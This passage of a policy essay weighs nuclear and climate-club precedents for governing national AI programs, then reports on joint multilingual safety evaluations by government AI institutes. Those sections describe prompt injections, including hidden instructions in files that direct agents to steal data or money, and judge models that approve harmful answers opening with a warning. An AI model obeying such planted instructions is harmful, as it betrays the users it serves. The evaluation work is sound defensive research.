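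- A few states want the bomb regardless. If they get it, their neighbors may no longer be willing to abstain.
- A superpower can coerce these states, but at a cost. If it acts alone, its rival can exploit the situation, for instance by befriending the state under pressure.
- The superpowers therefore have to enforce the rule together, including against their own allies. They can afford to do this only because few states need coercing.

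The regime thus had a small core, but it also needed wide consent. If thirty states had been determined to build the bomb, even two superpowers working together might not have been able to stop them. Daniel Verdier argues in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the superpowers used a mixture of threats and bribes, and left out some states for which compliance would have been too burdensome.

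Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers changed their minds because France and China became much harder to manage once they had the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubts this. He thinks the superpowers mainly wanted to stabilize Europe once each could destroy the other, and that the Soviet Union cared most about keeping the bomb from West Germany.

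Nuti also points out that both governments made exceptions. The Soviet Union refrained from criticizing India's 1974 test. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would set aside its objections to the Pakistani program for the time being. After failing to prevent the Israeli, South African and Pakistani programs, the United States settled for discouraging those countries from testing weapons or openly declaring that they had them.

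If this theory holds for AI, relations between the United States and China matter more than the number of national programs. Very few other states could come near the frontier soon, so the two would have few governments to persuade or coerce. But both would have to want to limit these programs, and at present they behave more like the superpowers of the 1950s. Chinese companies give away strong open-weight models, and an American company sells chips to the Korean, Japanese and Saudi programs. South Korea, the most advanced entrant, is an American ally, so American pressure would be more effective there but would also strain the alliance.

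The theory may also work less well when there are more than two great powers. In the same forum, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether China would be as willing to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union was. In January 2026, the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned that competition among the United States, China and Russia was already eroding the cooperation that the nuclear regime had depended on.

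### Why inspection is hard to accept

Even governments that would gain from an agreement may be unable to verify it safely. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. The first state gets better terms in their disputes as long as it doesn't arm, and it will comply if cheating is likely enough to lose it those terms. Inspections can make cheating easier to detect, but they may also reveal things that would help the monitoring state win a war or an arms race.

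In a simplified example with invented numbers, a secret program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year. Success is worth 10 to the cheater, and getting caught before then carries a penalty of 4. A year of cheating therefore gains 1 on average, before the penalty. If the chance of detection is p, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 4p, so cheating stops being worthwhile once p reaches about 28 percent. For a faster program, with a 20 percent chance of success, p must be at least 63 percent to deter cheating.

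Now suppose that inspections with a detection chance p above 50 percent would reveal so many military weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The states can still agree to limit the slow program, with p anywhere from 28 to 50 percent. They can't agree to limit the fast one, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the monitoring state would also expose the inspected state to attack.

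Coe and Vaynman show that without such side effects, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting cheating was. Their historical cases fit the argument. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

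How easily a ban can be verified also depends on the technology's physical form. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, involves a few large, slow plants. If states could produce the material freely but not turn it into weapons, verification could require inspections at many military bases, because weapons work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise. For AI, counting the chips in large data centers resembles verifying the first ban, while checking what those chips are doing resembles verifying the second. An inspector who can see a training run in detail may learn about the model's design, data and unreleased abilities, the things a competitor would most like to know.

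*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Detecting violations conflicts most with protecting secrets when the two uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated into the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI is moving toward meeting both conditions.

Some national programs have more to hide from inspectors than others. Switzerland's Apertus is already fully open, so inspectors could learn few secrets from its developers. A state program with military users would be much harder to inspect. More parties can also make the leading country less willing to accept inspection, because every government that receives the findings could leak them. The IAEA tries to prevent leaks by using its own international staff and keeping the details confidential, but member states may not trust this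 to protect something as easy to copy as a model.

### An IAEA or an NPT for AI

Several proposals would adapt nuclear institutions to AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, help members share in the technology's benefits. A companion agreement, modeled on the NPT's rules for exporters, would deny large numbers of advanced chips to states that did not meet the standards.

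Belfield argues that AI might be easier to control than nuclear technology because frontier training requires very large data centers and a steady supply of the newest chips. Many of the steps in making advanced AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Chips are also hard to stockpile because newer ones soon replace them, so a state that lost access to new chips would fall behind.

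Critics of the analogy say that governments agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons in 1957, when the IAEA was founded. Belfield replies that testing models can supply the missing evidence of danger. Others object that AI is intangible software. He answers that training a model is tangible, even if the finished model may not be. Some also claim that the IAEA itself failed, but he responds that, by most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance.

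Two problems remain. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. That would leave out half of the core that Coe and Vaynman's theory requires, and China could supply any state the agency tried to exclude. The nuclear institutions also took a long time to develop. The IAEA agreed on its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, whereas South Korea plans to start its frontier project in March 2027.

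*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies less on institutions. It combines nonproliferation with a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To prevent proliferation, governments would track chips as they track fissile material and protect model weights from theft. Under the deterrence plan, if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. Because every major power could do this, none could expect such an attempt to succeed.

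Deterrence of this kind faces objections that nuclear deterrence does not. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but rivals would have to decide when an AI project had become threatening enough to sabotage, perhaps on poor intelligence. Sabotage may only delay the project, and the victim can spread its computing across more sites or protect it better. More states near the frontier would make these problems worse, because each would be a possible target and might also attack by mistake.

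### Material, tests, a moving frontier and private firms

The nuclear regime depends on controlling fissile material, which can't be copied. Anyone with a file of model weights can copy it almost for free, and no government can recall weights once a developer has published them. Chips are a better counterpart to fissile material, which is why Belfield concentrates on them. Chip controls can limit who trains the strongest models, but they do much less to limit who uses existing ones. They also become less effective if developers learn to train good models with less compute or by distillation. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements, or training spread over many sites, would undermine his proposals.

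A nuclear test usually reveals that a state has the bomb, because seismographs detect the explosion. The end of a training run produces no comparable signal. But this contrast is weaker for national programs than for the leading companies, because most national AI programs publish their models, whereas Israel has kept its nuclear arsenal officially secret for decades. The hardest models to detect are the unreleased ones inside frontier companies.

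The third difference is how long a state's position lasts. Waltz observed that one side's better missiles do not make the other side's useless, because missiles, unlike battleships, don't have to fight each other. Britain's *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906. A state's place near the AI frontier is more like a battleship fleet, since it lasts only while the state keeps spending. Latency also fades as chips age and researchers leave. But older AI models can still be misused after newer ones appear, so a lasting agreement would have to address both that risk and states' changing positions at the frontier.

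Finally, states built the bomb themselves, while private firms lead in AI. NPT signatories could order their own weapons laboratories to comply, but the American government would need new laws to bind its AI companies. National AI programs are closer to the nuclear case, because the government usually provides money or chips and sometimes owns shares. A government that signed an agreement and wanted to enforce it should find it easier to control Noetra than the United States would to control Anthropic or OpenAI.

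### What carries over to late entrants

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is probably the most useful precedent for late entrants. France helped to found it in the 1970s, although it refused to join the NPT until 1992. It rejected the treaty's division of states into nuclear and nonnuclear powers but accepted the same export rules as its competitors. An AI developer becomes a supplier as soon as it publishes a strong model, and Noetra already plans to share its parameters with other Japanese developers. Late entrants could agree on which dangerous abilities to test for before publication without having to stop building models. The nuclear suppliers agreed on their rules only after India's nuclear test. AI suppliers would do better to agree before an entrant publishes a dangerous model, because a published model cannot be recalled.

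Sagan's concern about novices also applies to AI programs, including those far from the frontier. It suggests that experienced developers should share security and testing practices with entrants. Such help can carry risks, as civilian nuclear assistance sometimes moved states closer to the bomb. But advice on containing a model or protecting its weights seems much less likely to increase the model's capabilities than providing chips or training methods would be.

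The NPT's division of states by date would not work for frontier AI. The treaty could recognize five nuclear powers permanently because the relevant achievement, exploding a bomb, stayed the same. A list of permitted frontier states drawn up in 2026 could soon include some that had fallen behind and exclude one that had caught up. Such a list would also face the objection that Argentina raised in 1968 and Mottley raised in Barbados, that a few countries should not decide who may have the technology. Duties that apply to any developer above a given capability would work better as the frontier moves, though someone would have to keep measuring capability.

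The NPT's offer of peaceful technology also has no easy equivalent for AI. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons normally use about 90 percent, so a state can have nuclear electricity without bomb material. The peaceful and harmful uses of a general-purpose model are harder to separate, because the skill that lets it find and repair flaws in a country's software also lets it find flaws to attack. South Korea wants a frontier model partly for that skill.

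## Can a club with benefits and penalties hold many states to a safety standard?

Several AI policy researchers think a club could make up for the difficulties that extra developers cause, contrary to the last premise of the simple argument. A club is a group of states that gives members a benefit, or spares them a penalty, if they meet a standard. Most of the theory comes from work on climate agreements. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that a state can free-ride either by joining an agreement and breaking its rules or by never joining. Clubs are mainly a way to deal with states that would rather stay outside, whereas repeated games mainly address rule-breaking.

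### Why voluntary agreements stay small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. One of the best-known results of this work is that, under simple assumptions, no more than three states will cooperate. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives a short derivation.

Suppose any number of identical states can each make an effort x beyond what they would do alone. The effort leaves the state making it worse off by x²/2 on net, and every other state better off by x. The k members of an agreement choose the effort that is best for them as a group. Each unit of effort helps k − 1 other members, so each member chooses x = k − 1.

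A member pays (k − 1)²/2 and receives k − 1 from each of the k − 1 others, which leaves it with (k − 1)²/2. If it leaves, the remaining members reduce their effort to k − 2 each, and the leaver receives (k − 1)(k − 2) without paying anything. The gain from staying is therefore

(k − 1)²/2 − (k − 1)(k − 2) = −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

A member's gain from staying rather than leaving is positive in a group of two, zero in a group of three and negative in any larger group. In a group of four, for example, a member gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving. The limit is three members whether the world has five states or two hundred.

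Such a small agreement achieves little when there are many states. If ten states all cooperated, each would gain 40.5, or 405 in total. With three members, each member gains 2 and each of the seven outsiders gains 6, for a total of 48, about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

Higher stakes don't make it easier to keep states in the club in this model. If each unit of effort were worth ten times as much to other states, members would put in ten times as much effort, and the gains from staying and from leaving would both grow a hundredfold. States that agree AI is very dangerous may therefore want an agreement more but be no more willing to join it.

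The number of states that will cooperate depends on the assumptions. Harstad shows that more states can cooperate if they also invest in technology and choose how long their agreement lasts. When one state stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement, hoping the outsider will join the next one. Members invest less under a short agreement, which also hurts the outsider and gives it a reason to join.

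Three members would cover very little of the world's emissions, but they might be enough to slow frontier AI, since only two or three states are within a year of the frontier. In the model, full cooperation would become unstable if a fourth state got that close. This result is only suggestive, because the model adds up the states' efforts, while a single capable holdout can undo a slowdown. Evaluation norms and incident sharing need many more members in any case.

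### A tariff on outsiders

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a climate agreement enforced by a trade penalty. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, through a tax or tradable permits. Members would charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on all imports from non-members. The tariff would apply regardless of a product's carbon content because its purpose is to make states join. Nordhaus found that charges based on carbon content do little to increase participation. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so such charges would hardly affect its coal-fired power plants.

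Trade penalties avoid a weakness of repeated games, where members punish a defector by cooperating less and so hurt themselves. A small tariff hurts the outsider and usually benefits the country that charges it, because foreign exporters lower their prices to keep customers. Members therefore have no reason to forgive an outsider early.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India. Each region weighs the cost of cutting its emissions against the climate damage it would itself avoid and its gains or losses from tariffs. A club is stable only if no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

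In one example, the target price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, all the other high-income countries have joined the club, and the United States is deciding whether to join. With no tariff, joining would cost it an extra $11.6 billion a year in emissions cuts and save it only $3.4 billion in damages, a net loss of $8.2 billion. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining and charging the tariff itself. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

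Nordhaus ran the model with four target prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. The table gives some of the results.

| Target carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 percent | None |
| $25 | 1 percent | 9 |
| $25 | 2 percent or more | All |
| $50 | 2 percent | About 3, in shifting groups |
| $50 | 6 percent | 13 |
| $100 | 9 percent | About 4, in shifting groups |
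| $100 | 10 percent | Fewer than 15 |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the target carbon price. In the model, four times the price means four times the emissions cut, and the cost grows with the square of the cut. A club at $100 therefore costs its members about 16 times as much as one at $25, but a given tariff hurts an outsider no more than it would at $25. As regions drop out, fewer are left to charge the tariff, so the penalty shrinks. At medium tariff rates, the global average carbon price was lower with a target of $100 than with one of $50.

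An AI club could fail in the same way. The threat of penalties might persuade states to accept a duty to test their models but not to pause development. A club that demanded a pause could therefore end up with too few members to enforce even the tests.

Canada joined in 88 percent of all the combinations with a tariff, the EU in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. Regions tended to join if they traded a lot and could cut emissions cheaply.

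Nordhaus's results depend on outsiders never retaliating and on governments amending trade law to allow the tariffs. He warns of a serious danger to the trading system. He also left out catastrophic thresholds in the damage from emissions. With such a threshold, he suggests, a coalition might survive one member's departure but not several countries moving in and out. Many people expect AI risk to have such thresholds, so the stability he found may not carry over to AI.

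### Making a strict standard affordable

The 2015 model covers a single period. Nordhaus (2021) extended it to many periods in *Climate Club Futures* and found that a club can support deep emissions cuts if clean technology also improves quickly. Without better technology, the cuts cost more than the tariff can make states pay. The tariff is still needed when cuts are fairly cheap, because states free-ride without it.

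For AI, this suggests that research to make safety measures faster and cheaper would help a club as well as individual developers. A state with a struggling national developer has a strong reason to stay out of the club if a test for dangerous abilities takes three months and a large staff, but a modest penalty may be enough to persuade it to join if the test takes two days.

A larger penalty can also support a stricter standard. Bourany (2024), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, found that a 50 percent tariff could support a carbon price of $110 with nearly all countries taking part. Such a tariff would disrupt trade enormously, and governments might not believe the threat to impose it.

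Economists disagree about whether members should pay others to join. Nordhaus left payments out of his model because they give states something to fight over. If three regions split a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. Dutta and Mateen are more optimistic in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (2025). In their model, a club without payments has at most three members, but voluntary payments from members to non-members raise that to half of all countries. If non-members can make payments too, every country may join.

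### A small first tier

A club works best when it is already large, which makes it hard to start. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, notes that a club of only a few states has limited power to hurt outsiders by restricting trade and may provoke retaliation. Its members must also make expensive emissions cuts at home while cheaper ones elsewhere go unused.

Iverson proposes asking less of the outsiders. A few large economies form a first tier and set their own carbon prices. Other countries must charge a fixed fraction, called the match rate, of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. The first tier sets the match rate as high as it can without starting a trade war. Its members have a reason to raise their own prices because each increase also raises the carbon price in the rest of the world.

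In the main version of the model, the United States and the EU form the first tier, and the match rate is 43 percent. Global emissions cuts reach 32 percent of the efficient level, compared with 7 percent if every country acted alone and 9 percent if the United States and the EU formed an ordinary club. If the two don't cooperate fully with each other, perhaps because one is too big to punish, emissions cuts reach only 16 percent of the efficient level. Iverson also finds that China would not benefit from joining the first tier.

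Iverson acknowledges that critics could call the scheme "neocolonial bullying" and answers that the second tier would gain the most, since it gets the climate benefits at a lower cost. Middle powers might find this answer less convincing for AI, because they also want a say in the rules.

A tiered standard suits national AI programs better than a uniform one in some respects. The leading states could accept limits on how fast their developers advance, while states further back would only have to test their models, secure them and report incidents. But each state's tier would have to change with its distance from the frontier, since a close follower with lighter duties could overtake the leaders while they slowed down.

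### Clubs that states have tried

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a successful environmental club. Its members restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members and, from 1990, paid into a fund that helped poorer countries comply. Every UN member state eventually joined. Industry also developed affordable substitutes, so the case fits Nordhaus's later finding that penalties and better technology work together. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes to borrow the protocol's institutions for a carbon dioxide club. The club would have a uniform tariff, and only developed countries would have to subsidize breakthrough technologies.

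The G7 countries announced a Climate Club in 2022, and it started work in December 2023 with more than thirty members, not including China or India. Members discuss climate policy and cooperate on cleaner steel, cement and other heavy industry. The club has no common carbon price and, in Nordhaus's terms, a zero tariff on outsiders. The zero tariff may be why so many states were willing to join and why membership has little effect.

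The EU's carbon border charge has penalized imports of steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity since January 2026, based on the emissions from making them. Importers pay by buying certificates, and those for 2026 imports go on sale in February 2027. Importers can subtract any carbon price already paid abroad, so a foreign government that introduces its own carbon price keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. According to *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*, EU institutions have repeatedly said they hope the charge will lead other countries to adopt climate policies as strict as the EU's.

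India and China call the charge protectionist, and Russia started a dispute over it at the World Trade Organization in 2025. Others object that it is unfair to poor countries that export a lot of these goods to Europe. *How to navigate the EU’s CBAM trilemma* describes two remedies: reducing the charge for these countries or giving them money and technology to adapt. The charge will probably cut emissions less than a full club could. Iverson cites work by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour in which border charges barely raise global emissions cuts, while a club led by the United States, the EU and China could achieve 68 percent of the efficient level.

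### What an AI club could withhold

An AI club would probably rely on access to technology instead of general tariffs. Advanced chips, which few companies make, are the most powerful technology it could withhold, though a state would keep the chips it already has. Renting out cloud computing gives a supplier more continuous control, because the supplier can cut off a customer immediately.

A club could also deny outsiders its frontier models, as the United States briefly did in June 2026. Open-weight models would limit the harm, because the best of them are only months behind. An outsider could still use AI and would mainly lose its lead over attackers. The club could also close its markets to outsiders' AI products, which matters mostly to states whose developers hope to export.

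Withholding chips costs a country's own companies revenue, whereas a small tariff earns the country money. Those companies will lobby for exceptions, and foreign governments know it. In 2025, for example, the United States required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China and later reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

### Chips for Peace and certified jurisdictions

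*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) draws on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace to propose a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, for instance by restricting exports of chips and cloud computing.

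The plan combines a reward with a penalty. It depends on the allies' control of the chip supply and on the United States accepting the regulation it asks of others. It also leaves open how to bring in China, whose developers are closer to the frontier than those of any American ally.

Belfield also proposes making chip imports conditional on safety rules, and describes how governments could enforce the condition. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry. Inspectors would track it from owner to owner and carry out random audits. Later chips could have built-in location checks. Without such a system, a non-member could buy chips through a member.

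*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organization certify governments instead of companies. The organization would check whether a state's laws and regulators met a common standard, and the state would supervise its own developers. Members could then refuse to import products that contain or rely on AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states the chips they need.

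This division of work suits national programs because a government does not have to let foreign officials supervise its national developer. Countries that make no chips can also contribute by closing their markets. But a government that funds or owns a developer may supervise it too leniently, so the certifying organization would need to examine the government's supervisory decisions as well as its laws. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI system helped design a car or write its software.

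### What existing arrangements ask for

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered every country. The rule divided countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, countries such as China and Russia that already could not buy the chips, and a large middle group (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). States in the middle group faced limits on how many chips they could import, although data center operators could get more by meeting security requirements.

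This was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide chip club, but the conditions were mainly meant to prevent smuggling and the theft of model weights. They did not require governments to test their developers' models for dangerous abilities. Iverson's second tier has lighter duties, whereas the middle group here had less access and no clear way to earn a place among the close allies.

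Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that critics called the rule unrealistic and unenforceable, and that some NATO allies, including Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, disliked where it placed them. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and turned to deals with individual countries. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended attaching security measures to the deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia so that these states would not overtake the United States in AI computing. It also suggested giving other countries better AI applications to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing.

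Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing the supply of minerals, chips, computing and AI models. According to Brookings, it had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed the EU's membership. Access to American technology is evidently attractive. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) points out that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined within 48 hours of each other in January.

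Pax Silica asks its members for secure supply chains and, increasingly, loyalty, but it does not require them to meet a safety standard for frontier models. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which warned that states could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July with 29 members, including Kazakhstan, which had also signed up to Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

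China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft does not offer access to states that test their models or report incidents.

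The American chip controls, Pax Silica and the Chinese draft therefore use tools that a safety club would need, but none makes access depend on a safety standard for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act comes closer. Developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever they trained the models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market. But the law binds companies and does not reward or punish their governments.

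### How a national program changes the decision

A national program affects both what a state would lose outside a club and what it would have to do as a member. Suppose a club requires members to test their developers' strongest models, report incidents and delay any model that fails. All the values below are invented and measure annual gains or losses in the same arbitrary unit. The assumptions are:

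- Membership costs 2 for a state without a developer and 10 for a state with one, after subtracting the state's own benefit from the added safety.
- Losing foreign chips costs 6 for a state that only runs AI models and 12 for one that also trains them.
- Losing foreign frontier models costs 8, or 3 if the state has a good model of its own.
- Losing access to members' AI markets costs 2 and affects only states with a developer.
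- A domestic chip, where there is one, makes up for three-quarters of the lost foreign chips.

| State | Lost chips | Lost models | Lost markets | Total penalty | Cost of membership | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No developer | 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Own model, foreign chips | 12 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Own model, domestic chips | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The state without a developer joins easily because it has almost nothing to regulate. Relying on a foreign open-weight model might reduce its loss from 8 to 3, but it would still join.

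Training its own model on foreign chips makes a state less dependent on foreign models but more dependent on foreign chips. It therefore gains less from joining the club than a state with no developer, but faces a higher total penalty for staying out. Japan and South Korea are in this position. Brookings notes that Noetra's reliance on Nvidia processors will leave it exposed to American jurisdiction. For now, the two countries' programs may make a club that withholds chips more effective against them, even as they weaken the threat of withholding models.

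The state with domestic chips stays out, and a foreign supplier outside the club could keep the second state out too. If China sold the second state chips that made up for two-thirds of its loss, the total penalty would fall from 17 to 9, which is less than the burden of membership. A chip club without China would therefore weaken as Chinese chips improved and became available for export.

The penalty also has to outweigh everything the club demands. If the second state had to give up its Chinese partnerships as well, at a cost of 8, membership would cost 18 and it would stay out. The United States may face this problem if it uses access to chips to secure loyalty in its rivalry with China and later wants to use the same access to secure testing. A stricter safety standard that doubled the cost of membership to 20 would also keep the second state out.

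The example leaves out the possibility that several middle powers could retaliate. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the American technology industry with lithography machines, wafers, chip materials and advanced memory. If the club cut off South Korea, retaliation could interrupt production of the chips the club controls. Because a club could not easily coerce these states, they would probably have to be founding members with a say over the standard.

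Using the penalty may also weaken it. A state that loses access to chips has a strong reason to develop its own or find another supplier, whereas a tariff on a state's exports does not help it escape the next tariff. The June cut-off similarly increased governments' interest in domestic models. While states still depend on its chips, a club would do better to set a standard most of them can meet and make the conditions for access predictable.

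China is the hardest case because the United States already denies it the most advanced chips and so has fewer penalties left to threaten. The United States could still offer to relax its chip controls in return for verified safety commitments. Amodei's plan to coordinate with China while keeping the controls would rule out that offer, and the two governments would have to rely on their shared interest in avoiding a disaster.

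## Can evaluation norms be shared as more states have developers of their own?

A club that ties chips or market access to a safety standard needs tests that all its members accept. Nine countries and the European Union have worked on common tests since November 2024, through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Several of these governments also fund AI developers, so the Network's record gives some evidence on whether shared norms last when the testers' own governments start building models.

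### From safety institutes to measurement science

The US government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded the group under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Most take part through an AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced models.

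Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reconstructed who did what in the Network's three published joint exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and how well models' safeguards work in different languages. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise published by October 2026.

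In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a stronger focus on the science of measurement, and announces that the UK will coordinate the Network. The American account is more openly political. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says American participation aims for technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chinese officials would find it hard to join a group whose founder describes its own role that way.

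In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, listed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and say how uncertain their results are. They left five questions open, including whether evaluators should work from a risk model (an account of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm) and how much to publish when the details of a test might help someone misuse a model.

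### Testing safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language half of the second exercise. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes, copyright violations or invasions of privacy. Others were prompt injections, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions and, for instance, revealing a password. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language. A third model judged the responses, and native speakers at the participating institutes checked its judgments.

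Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and they were weakest against prompt injections. Japan's institute, which also ran the Japanese tests, found that injections succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English.

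The judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the sample needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this response, but the human did not.

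Such disagreements can change a result substantially. In one set of 400 Japanese responses from the first model, human annotators rejected 81, and the judge rejected 41 of those. For the second model, the humans rejected 30 and the judge rejected 11. A tester who relied on the judge alone would have reported failure rates of about 10 percent for the first model and 3 percent for the second, compared with about 20 and 7.5 percent based on the human annotations.

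Korea's four human reviewers also often disagreed with one another, and some changed their verdicts on a second look. Whether a request was harmful could also depend on national law. One prompt assumed that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was under copyright, but Canada's institute pointed out that Canadian copyright in Eliot's work had expired in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Even so, more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and non-English verdicts came from real differences in what the models wrote, not from annotators' subjectivity.

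### Testing agents

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe the third exercise, the Network's largest. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions to complete a task. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulations, so no agent could send real money or email. The tasks were of three kinds:

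- Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport.
- Some were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.
- Some were harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

One agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. An agent could fail by doing harm or by refusing a harmless task. Two judge models again checked the results, and they disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign.

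An agent that passed a test was not always safe. Canada's institute found that hidden instructions were less effective in Farsi than in English, apparently because the agents were worse at carrying them out. It expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If that is right, national programs that train models to be strong in a neglected language will remove some accidental protection, and their developers will need to test safeguards in that language themselves.

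The UK's institute led the cybersecurity tests, working with the EU AI Office and Australia. The testers ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks, ten times each. They agreed on a baseline, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than the wording of the instructions or the removal of a tool. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference.

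Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores more. On one of the benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. The instructions for one challenge misnamed a file, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Two institutes that tested the same model separately could thus report different results because of a typing error, a translation or a lenient judge, even if neither had any interest in the outcome.

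### Who runs the tests, and who is missing

The table compares the Network's members with the eleven states counted earlier as having their own model. The last two columns use the records that Adan and colleagues compiled.

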